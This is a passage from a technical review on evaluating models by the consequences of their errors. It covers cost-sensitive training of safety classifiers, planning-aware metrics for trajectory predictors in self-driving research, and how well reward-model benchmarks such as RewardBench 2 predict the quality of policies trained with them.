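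Plain estimation, which fits the model by maximum likelihood without using the costs, provably does at least as well as training on the costs if the model family includes the true distribution, there is plenty of data, and the expected cost and the best decision vary smoothly with the parameters. Regret then shrinks in proportion to 1/*n* for both methods, where *n* is the number of samples, but plain estimation is never more likely to exceed any given level of regret. This is because small errors in the parameters add regret in proportion to their square, and maximum likelihood gives the most precise estimates in large samples.

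If the family doesn't include the true distribution, more data can't in general reduce regret to zero, but the remaining regret is never higher with integrated training than with plain estimation. Suppose a shop's demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 units, and a missed sale costs nine times as much as an unsold unit. The best order is 9 units, with an expected cost of 4.5. But the shop models demand with an exponential distribution, which has a long tail of large values. Plain estimation correctly puts the average at 5, which leads to an order of 11.5 units, more than the shop could ever sell, at an expected cost of 6.5. Integrated training would put the average at 3.9, which is too low but leads to the best order of 9 units.

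Few models are exactly right, so Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025) study slightly wrong ones in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*. Plain estimation can still be better at avoiding large regrets if the model is nearly right. Integrated training gains the advantage as the model gets worse or the amount of data grows, because more data reduces random errors in the estimates but doesn't correct errors caused by using the wrong kind of model. *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (2025) describes the same trade-off and identifies which model errors bias the decision.

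Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020), in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization*, find a larger advantage for plain estimation when costs are linear. Their setting covers choosing a route and also yes-or-no classification. They assume that the model family includes the true average costs, that its complexity is limited, and that a model with small errors on average can't have very large errors in particular cases. Near-ties between the best option and the next best must also be rare. The chance of a gap smaller than *δ* has to shrink at least as fast as *δ*<sup>*α*</sup>, so a larger *α* means fewer near-ties. Apart from logarithmic factors, regret then shrinks at these rates:

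$$\text{plain estimation: } n^{-(1+\alpha)/2} \qquad \text{integrated training: } n^{-(1+\alpha)/(2+\alpha)}$$

If *α* is 1, eight times as much data cuts regret to about an eighth with plain estimation and a quarter with integrated training. Regret falls more slowly with integrated training because it uses only the decisions that a model leads to, and many different models lead to the same decisions on the training data. Without any limit on near-ties, regret falls at a rate of 1/√*n* with both methods.

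Hu and colleagues also ran an experiment on a 5 × 5 grid of roads, using SPO+ in place of integrated training. Plain training did better than SPO+ when the model could represent the true costs. SPO+ did better with a linear model that could not represent them, but that model's regret could still be high. A flexible model with plain training did almost as well as the correct model, and better than the same flexible model with SPO+. A developer with a poor model may therefore gain more from replacing it than from changing its loss function.

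Safety classifiers built on large language models are flexible, which favours plain training, although the theorems don't cover how such networks learn. Activation probes are often much simpler, so training them for a particular range of thresholds is more likely to help, though the evidence on probes described earlier was mixed.

### Weights in reward models and safety classifiers

Reward model developers often have data on how strongly people prefer one response to another. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, tested two ways to use it. Let *m* be 1 if the chosen response is slightly better, 2 if it is better and 3 if it is much better, and let *g* be its score minus that of the rejected response. With *σ*(*g*) as the Bradley-Terry probability that the chosen response wins, the two losses are

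$$\text{scaled loss} = -m \log \sigma(g) \qquad \text{margin loss} = -\log \sigma(g - m)$$

The scaled loss treats a strong preference like three copies of a slight one. The margin loss pushes the scores further apart when the preference is stronger. If the chosen response is much better and scores two points higher than the rejected one, the scaled loss is 0.38 and the margin loss is 1.31.

Wang and colleagues trained 70-billion-parameter reward models on 6,766 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. The models trained with the ordinary loss and the margin loss both scored 91.5%, and the one trained with the scaled loss scored 92.7%. Scaling raised accuracy on safety prompts from 90.5% to 93.2% but lowered it on reasoning from 97.9% to 96.0%. When training started from a model that already predicted helpfulness ratings, the ordinary, margin and scaled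 losses led to scores of 92.7%, 93.0% and 93.7%, respectively.

These results show that weights can improve ranking accuracy, but they don't show that the remaining errors do less harm. One response can be much better than another just because it is clearer, so a strong preference doesn't necessarily mean that the wrong choice would do severe harm. Strong preferences may also be more reliable labels, in which case giving them extra weight would help regardless of how much harm the errors do.

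Developers also choose the size of the weights largely by judgement. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a steeper scale, with a weight of 1 for two responses of the same quality level, 3 for adjacent levels and 10 for a good response against a bad one. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) criticise such weights as ad hoc. Their method learns from the data how large a score gap corresponds to "slightly better" or "significantly better", and they report that it matches or beats the hand-set versions on chat, reasoning and safety benchmarks. On held-out comparisons, it predicted the strength of preference to within one level about 85% of the time. The learned gaps reflect how annotators use the labels, so a developer would still have to decide what each kind of error costs.

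Recent safety classifiers use training weights for other purposes:

- *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) trains a classifier that checks a response as a model writes it. Words near the point where a response turns harmful get five times the normal weight in the first phase of training and three times in the second, so that the classifier learns when to intervene.
- *SafeVision* (2025) gives the verdict on an image more weight than the explanation, and reports better performance as a result.
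- *StepGuard* (2026) weights safe and unsafe examples by how many of each there are. Changing the mix of examples in training shifted the classifier's F1 score by 1.92 points without these weights and by 0.74 points with them.

None of these weights depends on how severe a harm is, so they provide little evidence about severity weighting. A direct test would be to train one classifier with severity weights and another without, adjust the second classifier's predictions for the costs, and compare the total harm from their errors.

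### Adjusting the threshold or changing the target

Developers of safety classifiers and monitors should usually start by training without the costs if an error's cost depends only on its type. They can then calibrate the model's probabilities to the base rate in deployment and set the threshold from the cost ratio. If they later revise the ratio, they only have to move the threshold. They can also set a separate threshold for each case if they know the stakes in advance.

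A classifier trained with class weights doesn't give ordinary probabilities, but a developer can approximately recover them by dividing each class's predicted probability by that class's weight and rescaling the results to sum to 1. With a 99-to-1 weight, a prediction of 84% converts back to 5%. The conversion can't add distinctions that the classifier never learned to make.

If the model is too simple to give accurate probabilities, the usual threshold may be wrong. Dominitz and Manski point out that the predictions of a misspecified model depend on how the researcher fits it, for example by least squares or maximum likelihood. The developer can choose a new threshold by measuring costs on held-out data, and can also try a more flexible model. If neither is enough, weighted or decision-focused training is worth testing, using the best threshold for each candidate model.

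Changing the threshold won't help if the model predicts the wrong quantity. Suppose one request has a 10% chance of causing harm as bad as five false alarms, and another has a 2% chance of causing harm as bad as 500. The service should allow the first and block the second, but any threshold on probability that blocks the second also blocks the first. The developer needs a model that predicts expected harm, or separate predictions of probability and severity. A later section describes a similar change to the training labels used in overseeing agents.

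Reward models need a different approach because a system that picks the highest-scoring response has no threshold to move. To rank dangerous responses lower, a developer can give severe errors more weight in training, or train a second model to predict expected harm and subtract a multiple of its output from the reward. With the second method, the developer can change the weight given to harm without retraining either model.

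## Trajectory prediction, where the metric was checked against the driving

In the route problems above, researchers knew the true cost of every road, so they could calculate the regret of any decision. Nobody knows the equivalent costs for driving in traffic, but researchers can put a prediction model in a simulated car, let the car drive, and compare how well it drives with the model's score on recorded data. This directly tests whether a better score leads to better decisions.

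Many self-driving systems divide the work between modules. Perception locates nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians. A trajectory predictor forecasts where each will be over the next few seconds, often as several possible paths with a probability for each. The planner uses these forecasts to choose a path for the car that avoids collisions, makes progress and gives a smooth ride. Like a monitor or a reward model, a trajectory predictor does good or harm only through how the rest of the system uses its output.

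### Displacement error

The standard measures are distances. Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between the predicted and true positions over the whole forecast, and final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step:

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \hat x_t - x_t \rVert \qquad \text{FDE} = \lVert \hat x_T - x_T \rVert$$

Here *x*<sub>t</sub> is the road user's true position at step *t*, *x̂*<sub>t</sub> is the predicted position and *T* is the number of steps. For predictors that give several paths, commonly six, researchers usually report minADE and minFDE, which measure only the error of the best path. A predictor whose paths have average errors of 0.4, 1.8, 2, 2.4, 3 and 5 metres has a minADE of 0.4 metres, even if it gave the best path a probability of only 1%.

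*Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the top 100 entries on the Argoverse 2 leaderboard differ by less than 15 centimetres on these measures, and the top 20 on Waymo's differ by 8 centimetres.

Displacement error doesn't depend on the direction of the error. Suppose a cyclist rides straight ahead in the next lane. One predictor forecasts that the cyclist will drift 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres towards the car's path over three steps, and another forecasts the same drift away from it. Both have an ADE of 1 metre and an FDE of 1.5 metres, but the first forecast may make the car brake unnecessarily, while the second doesn't affect how it drives.

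### Weighting errors by their effect on the plan

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed planning KL divergence (PKL), which measures how much an error changes the car's plan. They designed it for the perception module. They first trained a neural network on recorded driving to predict where a car will go, given the objects around it. This network plans once from the true objects and once from the objects that a detector reports, and PKL adds up the difference between the two plans over the next few seconds:

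$$\text{PKL} = \sum_{\Delta} D_{KL}\big(p(x_{t+\Delta} \mid \text{true objects}) \,\|\, p(x_{t+\Delta} \mid \text{detected objects})\big)$$

Here *x* is the car's own position and *D*<sub>KL</sub> is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose that at one time step the car can only carry on or brake. Given the true objects, the planner assigns a 90% probability to carrying on. The detector then reports a car ahead that doesn't exist, and the probability falls to 20%. That step adds 0.9 ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.8), or 1.15. If the non-existent car were parked well behind instead, the plan wouldn't change and the step would add nothing.

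PKL measures how much the plan changes, not how much harm the change does, and it has no cost ratio. If the detector missed a real car and the probability of braking fell from 90% to 20%, PKL would again be 1.15, although a crash is far worse than needless braking.

In scenes where PKL and the standard metrics disagreed, people agreed with PKL 79% of the time. This supports using PKL to assess single scenes, but it may not change which detector a developer chooses. *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) scored three detectors with both PKL and mean average precision, a standard accuracy score. It found differences at junctions, in dense traffic and at high speed, but both metrics ranked the detectors in the same order over all scenes.

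Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Rethinking Trajectory Forecasting Evaluation*, object that PKL depends on one particular planner, so a bad score may be the planner's fault. They start from displacement error and give more weight to errors that matter to the car's plan. Their method learns a planning cost function from examples of driving, with terms for progress, effort and closeness to others. It then calculates *g*, how strongly that cost responds to a small shift in a road user's predicted position. In their worked example, the weighted error for *N* road users is

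$$\text{planning-aware ADE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{a=1}^{N} \big(1 + \max(0,\ g_a - g_a^{\text{true}})\big) \times \text{ADE}_a$$

where *g*<sup>true</sup> is the same quantity for the path that the road user really took. In the example, another vehicle approaches head-on, and two forecasts of its path each have an ADE of 0.075. One veers into the car's path and has a *g* of 0.90. The other steers away and has a *g* of 0.21. The true path has a *g* of 0.57, so the weights are 1 + 0.33 = 1.33 and 1. The weighted errors are 0.100 and 0.075, which makes the first 33% higher. (The paper gives the difference as 25%, which is how far the second is below the first.)

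This formula has two weaknesses as a measure of an error's consequences. First, an error that can't affect the plan still counts in full, because no weight falls below 1. Second, only forecasts that overstate the danger get extra weight. The forecast that steers away gets the lower score, even though it makes a head-on approach look safer than it is, much as a monitor's miss does.

In *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation* (2021), Ivanovic and Pavone applied the method to real driving data. The high weights went to sensible cases, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road or a vehicle merging, while the nearest road users were often people on the pavement who were irrelevant to the driving. These experiments didn't test whether a car drives better with the predictor that scores best.

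*Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) objects to PKL on different grounds, arguing that some perception errors greatly change the costs a planner calculates but barely change its final plan. Under decision-weighted loss, such an error is harmless on that occasion. It may still be a warning, because the same error could have changed the decision in a slightly different scene.

### Eight predictors in a running simulation

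*What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Tran, Wu and colleagues, 2023) compared predictors' displacement error with how well a simulated car drove when using them. Two of the ten predictors chosen were too slow to run in the car. The other eight ranged from a formula that assumes constant speed to neural networks that use road maps. The predictors were trained on data from the same simulator, so unfamiliar surroundings can't explain a mismatch between their scores and the driving.

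They paired each predictor with two planners: RVO, which treats forecasts as certain and plans only a short way ahead, and DESPOT, which allows for uncertainty and for the reactions of other road users. In each experiment, they tested every predictor in 50 scenarios, with the car following a 50-metre route through crowded streets based on real maps. The driving score was the plain average of three rescaled measures: how rarely anyone came within a metre of the car, its average speed and the smoothness of the ride.

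ADE on recorded data, which Tran and colleagues call static ADE, had no significant correlation with the driving score. With DESPOT, the car tended to drive better when the predictor had larger errors, though this could have been chance. Dynamic ADE, measured while the car was driving with each predictor, was much more closely related to the driving score.

They also tried other changes to the measure, one at a time. The table shows how far each moved the correlation towards the expected result, in which lower error goes with better driving:

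| Change to the measure | RVO | DESPOT |
|---|---|---|
| Include road users who were partly out of sight | −0.22 | 0.16 |
| Count only road users that may affect the car's plan | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Score the best of several predicted paths | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Measure the error in the running simulation | 0.77 | 1.16 |
| Total gap to a perfect correlation | 1.00 | 1.65 |

From the totals, the correlation between static ADE and the driving score works out to about zero for RVO and +0.65 for DESPOT. With dynamic ADE, the correlations were about −0.77 and −0.51. With only eight predictors, a correlation as strong as −0.51 would arise by chance about one time in five, so the evidence for DESPOT is weaker than its large gain suggests. The gains overlap, so those for RVO add up to more than the total.

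The same predictor makes different errors when it is used to drive a car, because the recorded traffic was reacting to whoever was driving at the time. If a predictor predicts that a merging van will give way, the car may hold its speed, and the van may then brake. If it predicts that the van will push in, the car slows down and the van merges. The traffic therefore depends partly on the predictor, and static ADE doesn't measure this effect. Tran and colleagues call this difference between recorded traffic and traffic that reacts to the car the dynamics gap.

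Counting only relevant road users is the closest of these changes to cost weighting, and it closed about a fifth as much of the gap as measuring error in the simulation did. But this weighting is crude, since each road user counts either fully or not at all. The study didn't test PKL or Ivanovic and Pavone's weights, so a better weighting might have closed more of the gap. Scoring the best of several paths, which requires only recorded data, also helped a lot with RVO.

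Dynamic ADE counts a metre of error the same wherever it occurs, so its advantage came from measuring errors in the right situations. Weighting those errors by cost would be a separate improvement. But a developer who can run the simulation can choose a predictor without dynamic ADE, by comparing how well the car drives with each one.

That comparison still requires someone to decide what good driving is. It counts rescaled gains in comfort and safety equally, so someone who valued safety more could rank the predictors differently from the same runs. The simulator also gave the car perfect perception, which real cars lack.

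### Slow predictions and simple planners

Recorded data also leave out the time a prediction takes. Tran and colleagues tested this by changing how fast the simulation ran while DESPOT was planning. At 30 Hz the simulation ran in real time. At 3 Hz and 1 Hz it ran ten and thirty times slower, which gave the planner more time to think. The table shows the driving scores:

| Predictor | Time per prediction | 30 Hz | 3 Hz | 1 Hz |
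|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 1 ms | 0.753 | 0.771 | 0.761 |
| Constant acceleration | 1 ms | 0.739 | 0.774 | 0.779 |
| LSTM (recurrent network) | 10 ms | 0.644 | 0.753 | 0.766 |
| Social LSTM | 14 ms | 0.649 | 0.715 | 0.733 |
| HiVT (transformer) | 24 ms | 0.616 | 0.730 | 0.753 |
| LaneGCN (graph network) | 24 ms | 0.637 | 0.711 | 0.742 |
| Nearest neighbour | 224 ms | 0.526 | 0.648 | 0.692 |
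| Social nearest neighbour | 248 ms | 0.530 | 0.633 | 0.677 |

In real time, the car drove best by a wide margin with the two simplest and fastest predictors, constant velocity and constant acceleration. When the predictors had more time to compute, the neural networks nearly caught up, and at 1 Hz the LSTM did better than constant velocity. No network beat constant acceleration, however much time it had.

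Bouzidi and colleagues tested newer predictors on 50 recorded scenes that required the car to interact with others. The other road users replayed their recorded movements instead of reacting, so the experiment leaves out most of the dynamics gap and mainly shows how planners use predictions. One planner used only the most probable path for each road user. The other prepared contingency plans for several paths. The researchers also included an oracle, which knew exactly what every road user would do:

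| Predictor | minADE (metres) | Driving score, single-path planner | Driving score, contingency planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0 | 0.746 | 0.881 |
| Wayformer | 0.50 | 0.654 | 0.837 |
| MTR | 0.60 | 0.697 | 0.818 |
| MTR-Mini | 0.64 | 0.697 | 0.850 |
| Autobot | 0.60 | 0.585 | 0.790 |
| Simple extrapolation | 2.23 to 3.89 | 0.697 | 0.748 |

Simple extrapolation tied with MTR when used with the single-path planner, even though its errors were several times as large. It came last with the contingency planner, because that planner could use better forecasts. Giving the single-path planner perfect forecasts instead of MTR's raised its score by 0.05, while keeping MTR and switching to the contingency planner raised the score by 0.12. MTR-Mini has 86% fewer parameters than MTR and did at least as well with both planners. With 50 scenes, a single collision changes the collision rate by two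 percentage points, so small differences may be due to chance.

The two studies disagree about one possible explanation, that the forecasts are inconsistent over time. Bouzidi and colleagues found that the single-path planner did worse with predictors that kept changing their forecasts from one moment to the next. Tran and colleagues found only a weak relationship between this inconsistency and how well either of their planners drove.

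### Scoring by scenario

Da, Isele and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, tested one planner with three predictors in turn, using many more scenarios (9,059), and correlated each predictor's scores with how well the car drove. They reversed the sign of displacement error so that a higher score meant a more accurate forecast. The correlations with overall driving performance ran from about −0.34 to −0.42 across ADE, FDE and their variants, so the car tended to drive worse where the forecasts were more accurate.

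Da and colleagues propose a score that depends on the situation. A neural network estimates *P*, the probability that a scenario is critical, such as a busy junction. The score, ED-Eva, then rewards a wide spread of predicted paths in critical scenarios and accuracy in simple ones:

$$\text{score} = P \times \text{spread} - (1-P) \times \text{ADE}$$

The idea is that a planner at a junction needs warning of everything a nearby car might do. ED-Eva's correlations with driving performance were positive for all three predictors, but only 0.18, 0.22 and 0.27. The highest accounts for about 7% of the variation in performance. Spread alone correlated more strongly with performance, but the correlation was negative for two predictors (−0.59) and positive for the third (+0.61).

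These correlations seem to compare scenarios for a single predictor, whereas a developer has to compare predictors. This difference could explain the correlations' surprising sign. Slow traffic is easy to forecast but lowers the car's efficiency, so accurate forecasts and poor driving scores could occur together even if accuracy always helped. Lower displacement error did go with lower efficiency in the data. Researchers would have to compare different predictors on the same scenarios to find out whether a more accurate predictor improves driving.

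### When recorded data are enough

Running the whole system is slow and the results vary, so a good score on recorded data would be useful. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for complete driving systems, which produce the car's own path. "Open-loop" refers to scores on recorded data. Among seven systems, displacement error was not significantly related to driving in simulation (a rank correlation of −0.36). Among eight systems, a score called PDMS had a rank correlation of 0.90:

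$$\text{PDMS} = \text{no collision} \times \text{on the road} \times \frac{5 \times \text{safety margin} + 2 \times \text{comfort} + 5 \times \text{progress}}{12}$$

To calculate PDMS, testers play out the car's planned path for four seconds among recorded traffic. A collision that is the car's fault can reduce the score to zero, however closely the path follows the human driver's. PDMS therefore measures the consequences of a plan, with explicit penalties for bad ones, though it still uses a fixed dataset.

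The published figures also give a rough estimate of selection regret, the driving score lost by using a metric to choose a system. The system with the lowest displacement error had a driving score of 37.7 and the best system had 65.9, so choosing by displacement error would lose 28 points. The system with the highest PDMS scored 83.0 and the best scored 89.2, a loss of 6 points. Repeated runs of the same system vary by about 5 points. The two comparisons use different systems and slightly different rules. Newer systems may also be better at everything, so the correlation between PDMS and driving score doesn't prove that PDMS measures the right things. Still, this is the best evidence here for scoring consequences on recorded data, and it is more favourable than Tran and colleagues' result for counting only relevant road users.

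The clearest error in the PDMS ranking was the placing of SafeDrive, a cautious system that came third on PDMS but only fifth in simulation. It had the best scores for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping a safe margin. A car that drives slightly too slowly loses little in four seconds, but over a whole route it may miss a green light, wait through the red, fall further behind and run out of time. Recorded traffic also can't brake or swerve when the car cuts in, which makes aggressive driving look safer than it is.

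Recorded data can also be enough for comparing similar models. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), a report from Waymo, found that training one family of models with more computing power steadily reduced failures in simulated driving, much as it reduced errors on recorded data. Wang and colleagues note that this relationship between the two measures does not hold across different kinds of model. A developer could therefore use recorded data to compare versions of one model and save simulation for choosing between designs.

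Simulation has its own errors. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that results depend on the simulator's physics, the car's controller and chance, and recommends using both kinds of test.

Closed-loop testing is most useful when a model's output changes its later inputs, as with monitors and reward models. A safety classifier that screens unrelated requests affects its later inputs less, unless attackers learn from its refusals.

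### Selection regret for models of human behaviour

Robots can learn by practising with simulated people, and researchers usually judge these simulated people by how closely they resemble real ones. Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, tested whether such scores identify the best practice partners. They used eight models of drivers on a motorway and six models of a person handing over an object. They trained a separate policy with each model, then tested every policy against all the models of that task, which they had refitted to separate data. For each metric, they calculated a normalised selection regret:

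$$\text{regret} = \frac{\text{best reward} - \text{reward of the metric's choice}}{\text{best reward} - \text{worst reward}}$$

A metric scores 0 if the training partner it ranks first is the best one, and 1 if it is the worst. Fréchet distance, a common measure of how closely generated data match real data, scored 1.00 on the handover task in all 14 versions tested. Another metric, which averaged the differences between hand-picked features such as speed and acceleration, ranked the best partner first on the motorway task but the worst first on the handover task. No metric was reliable across both tasks and all representations of movement.

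Three of the learned driver models crashed in 45% to 63% of their runs, yet some of the policies trained with such models did better than those trained with more realistic ones. Jiang and colleagues suggest that training with difficult drivers prepares a policy for more situations. Difficulty alone wasn't enough, because policies trained with drivers that accelerated and steered at random did badly.

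Training a policy with the same driver model used to test it didn't guarantee the best result either. A policy trained with IDM, a standard driver model, earned an average reward of 26.9 when tested against IDM, but policies trained with five other models earned more in the same test. The driver models were training partners and didn't supply forecasts to a planner, so the result is weak evidence about trajectory predictors. It is more relevant to reward models, which also shape a policy during training.

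## Whether reward model accuracy predicts the trained policy

Researchers can test a reward model's benchmark score the same way they test displacement error, by using the model for its intended task and measuring the result. Ranking accuracy predicts the result fairly well when the model is used to choose among responses in best-of-N sampling, but much less reliably when it is used to train a policy with RLHF.

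### How the benchmarks score a reward model

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) was the first widely used benchmark for reward models. Each test item pairs a chosen response with a rejected one, such as correct code with a buggy version of the same code. Four sections (chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning) count equally towards the final score, and a fifth section of older preference datasets counts half as much as each of the others.

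RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, has 1,865 prompts in six domains:

| Domain | Prompts | What the reward model has to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Factual errors |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Whether a response obeys a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" |
| Math | 183 | The correct answer |
| Safety | 450 | When to refuse a request and when to help |
| Focus | 495 | Whether a response answers the question asked |
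| Ties | 102 | That several answers can be equally good |

About 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 are previously unreleased questions from real users, so they are less likely to appear in reward models' training data. In every domain except Ties, the model has to score one right response above three wrong ones. Reward models typically score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first RewardBench.

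The six domains count equally in the final score, so a prompt's weight depends on how many prompts its domain has, not on how much harm an error could do. One math prompt has 2.7 times the weight of one focus prompt. The next section covers a version of accuracy that accounts for harm.

The Ties score depends on the gaps between a reward model's scores as well as their order. One prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow. Suppose a reward model gives "red" 5.0, "green" 4.6, "blue" 4.2 and the wrong answer "brown" 3.0. It ranks every right answer above the wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong (at least 1.2) is larger than the spread among the right answers (0.8). If "red" scored 9.0 instead, the order would still be correct, but the model would lose credit because the spread would grow to 4.8. A policy trained on those scores would gain more reward from always answering "red" than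 from avoiding wrong answers.

### Choosing among responses

Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models in best-of-N sampling. A small language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, generated 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills. For each prompt, the researchers graded the response that each reward model scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of the responses it selected was 0.87.

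That figure may be lower for stronger systems. Malik and colleagues chose a fairly weak generator because better ones produced mostly correct responses, which left the reward models few incorrect ones to rule out.

*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark with 49 everyday scenarios and more than 18,000 pairs of responses. It also has a harder test, in which the reward model must rank one good response above every response in a list of worse ones. Reward models that ranked higher on RMB tended to do better when picking the best of five responses to prompts from other benchmarks. The harder test generally predicted these results better than the pairs did, and the first RewardBench predicted them poorly.

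RMB also shows that an average score can hide large differences between reward models. Among the top ten, the rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of −0.57. On the harder test, Eurus-RM-7b scored 67.9% for helpfulness and 54.3% for harmlessness, while Starling-RM-34B scored 60.4% and 67.4%. Starling has the higher average if the two scores are weighted equally, but Eurus overtakes it if helpfulness gets more than about 1.75 times the weight of harmlessness.

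Accuracy has several advantages for a developer who only wants to select responses. RewardBench 2 takes about eight minutes to run on a typical reward model with 8 billion parameters. Everyone can run the same test and compare results without first agreeing on how much each kind of error matters.

### Training with the same reward models

Malik and colleagues also used 17 of their reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO. The policy scored 54.1 on a set of nine tests before this training. The table compares the reward models' benchmark scores with their results in both uses:

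| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-N | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from the policy's own lineage, trained on similar prompts | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Two from the same lineage, trained on different prompts | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Three built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Three trained on reversed preferences | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |

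The reward model with the highest benchmark score also did best in best-of-N sampling, so choosing by accuracy would have given zero selection regret. For PPO, the same choice would have produced a policy that scored 54.5, barely better than before training. The best policy scored 60.7, although its reward model scored only 55.6 on the benchmark. The selection regret was therefore 6.2 points, almost all of the available improvement.

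The correlation between benchmark score and policy score is 0.72 across all 17 reward models, but −0.72 without the three trained on reversed preferences. The benchmark was good at identifying very bad reward models, but among the others a higher score tended to go with a worse policy. The Llama-based models account for much of this negative correlation. Among the nine well-matched models, a 19-point gap in benchmark score made almost no difference to the policy.

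Tulu and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, and differ only in their later training. Even this mismatch removed most of the benefit of PPO, and the gap remained when the researchers weakened the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point. They also found that reward models slightly favour responses from their own lineage, but did not show that this caused the poor results.

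Other benchmarks would have led to similar choices. A Llama-based model scored highest on each of three others: the first RewardBench, RM-Bench and a set of questions with checkable answers. Selection regret ranged from 4.3 to 6.2 points. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own setup instead of downloading the model.

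### Why training is harder to predict

Best-of-N sampling chooses from responses the policy already writes, and it makes any particular response at most N times as likely. Suppose a reward model greatly overrates a flattering phrase that appears in one response in 10,000. With 16 samples, at most 0.16% of the answers users receive would contain it. But PPO rewards the phrase whenever it appears, which makes it more common in the next round, and eventually the policy may use it in every answer.

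A fixed test set is unlikely to reveal this fault. Assuming four responses per prompt, RewardBench 2 has roughly 7,500 responses, so on average fewer than one would contain the phrase. This resembles the dynamics gap in driving, where a predictor's forecasts changed the traffic it later had to predict. A KL penalty limits how far the policy can move but doesn't correct the reward model's mistake.

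### Human votes on the trained models

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tested which measures of a reward model predict whether people like the model trained with it. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine reward models scored all the responses. For each prompt, each reward model's top-scoring response became the chosen one, and a response from a random place in its ranking became the rejected one.

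The researchers then trained a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's choices. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy to favour the chosen responses in a fixed dataset. Users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous models, cast 12,190 votes comparing the trained models' answers.

Four of the nine trained models scored slightly below the original Llama, though within the margin of error. The best and worst were 44 points apart, so people would prefer the best to the worst in about 56% of comparisons.

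Frick and colleagues compared these results with 12 metrics, together called Preference Proxy Evaluations. Seven metrics measure agreement with earlier human votes:

- Accuracy on pairs of responses was the best predictor of all.
- Three metrics had some predictive value: how well the reward model reproduces each AI system's win rates against the others, how clearly it separates the systems, and how often its confident verdicts match people's.
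- Two rank correlations, Spearman's and Kendall's, had almost none. They measure whether the reward model puts 20 AI systems in the right order overall, which says little about its judgement of individual responses.
- The seventh was a Brier score.

The other five metrics use questions with checkable answers. Two of them, accuracy and AUROC, predicted the votes better than the three based on best-of-N sampling. One of those three is the average squared difference between the correctness of the response the reward model picks and that of the best one available, which equals the average regret because each response is scored as either right or wrong. Its worse performance is evidence that a regret measure won't always predict better than accuracy. But it treated all wrong answers as equally bad, so the experiment did not test a measure that weights errors by harm.

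Across nine reward models, the overall correlation between the new benchmark and the votes was 0.77 (95% confidence interval roughly 0.2 to 0.95). Scoring reward models on the kinds of prompt they handled worst raised the correlation for accuracy to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest this is because a policy can exploit any weak area during training. Scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with the votes among these top models.

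The experiment is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning than the paper's title suggests. With DPO, the reward model scores responses only once, before training starts, so the policy has no chance to find new responses that the reward model overrates. The researchers note that metrics based on best-of-N sampling may be more useful for methods in which the policy is more likely to find such responses.

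### A synthetic test with a known true reward

Nobody has a formula for what people really want, so Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) used reward models as a substitute in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten, each on data with a different share of the preferences reversed. Each model took a turn as the "golden" reward, which stood for true human preferences, while the other nine served as imperfect versions of it, giving 90 pairs.

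For each pair, they measured how often the imperfect model agreed with the golden one about which of two responses was better. They then optimised a policy with each model and calculated the share of the possible improvement that the imperfect one achieved:

$$\text{share achieved} = \frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}$$

*J* is a policy's average golden reward, *π*₀ is the original policy, *π* is the policy optimised with the imperfect model and *π*\* is the one optimised with the golden model. If the average starts at 2 and reaches 5 with the imperfect model and 6 with the golden one, the gains are 3 and 4, so the imperfect model's share of the golden model's gain is 75%.

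The rank correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-N sampling and 0.61 for PPO. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak because reward models with similar accuracy often led to quite different policies. The most accurate reward model often did not produce the best policy. On a scale where always ranking first scores 1 and always ranking second scores 0.5, its policy scored 0.63 with best-of-N and 0.52 with PPO.

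In another set of PPO runs, adding a moderate KL penalty raised the rank correlation from 0.48 to 0.67 but lowered this second score from 0.52 to 0.40, so accuracy became a better guide to the overall ranking but a worse guide to which came first.

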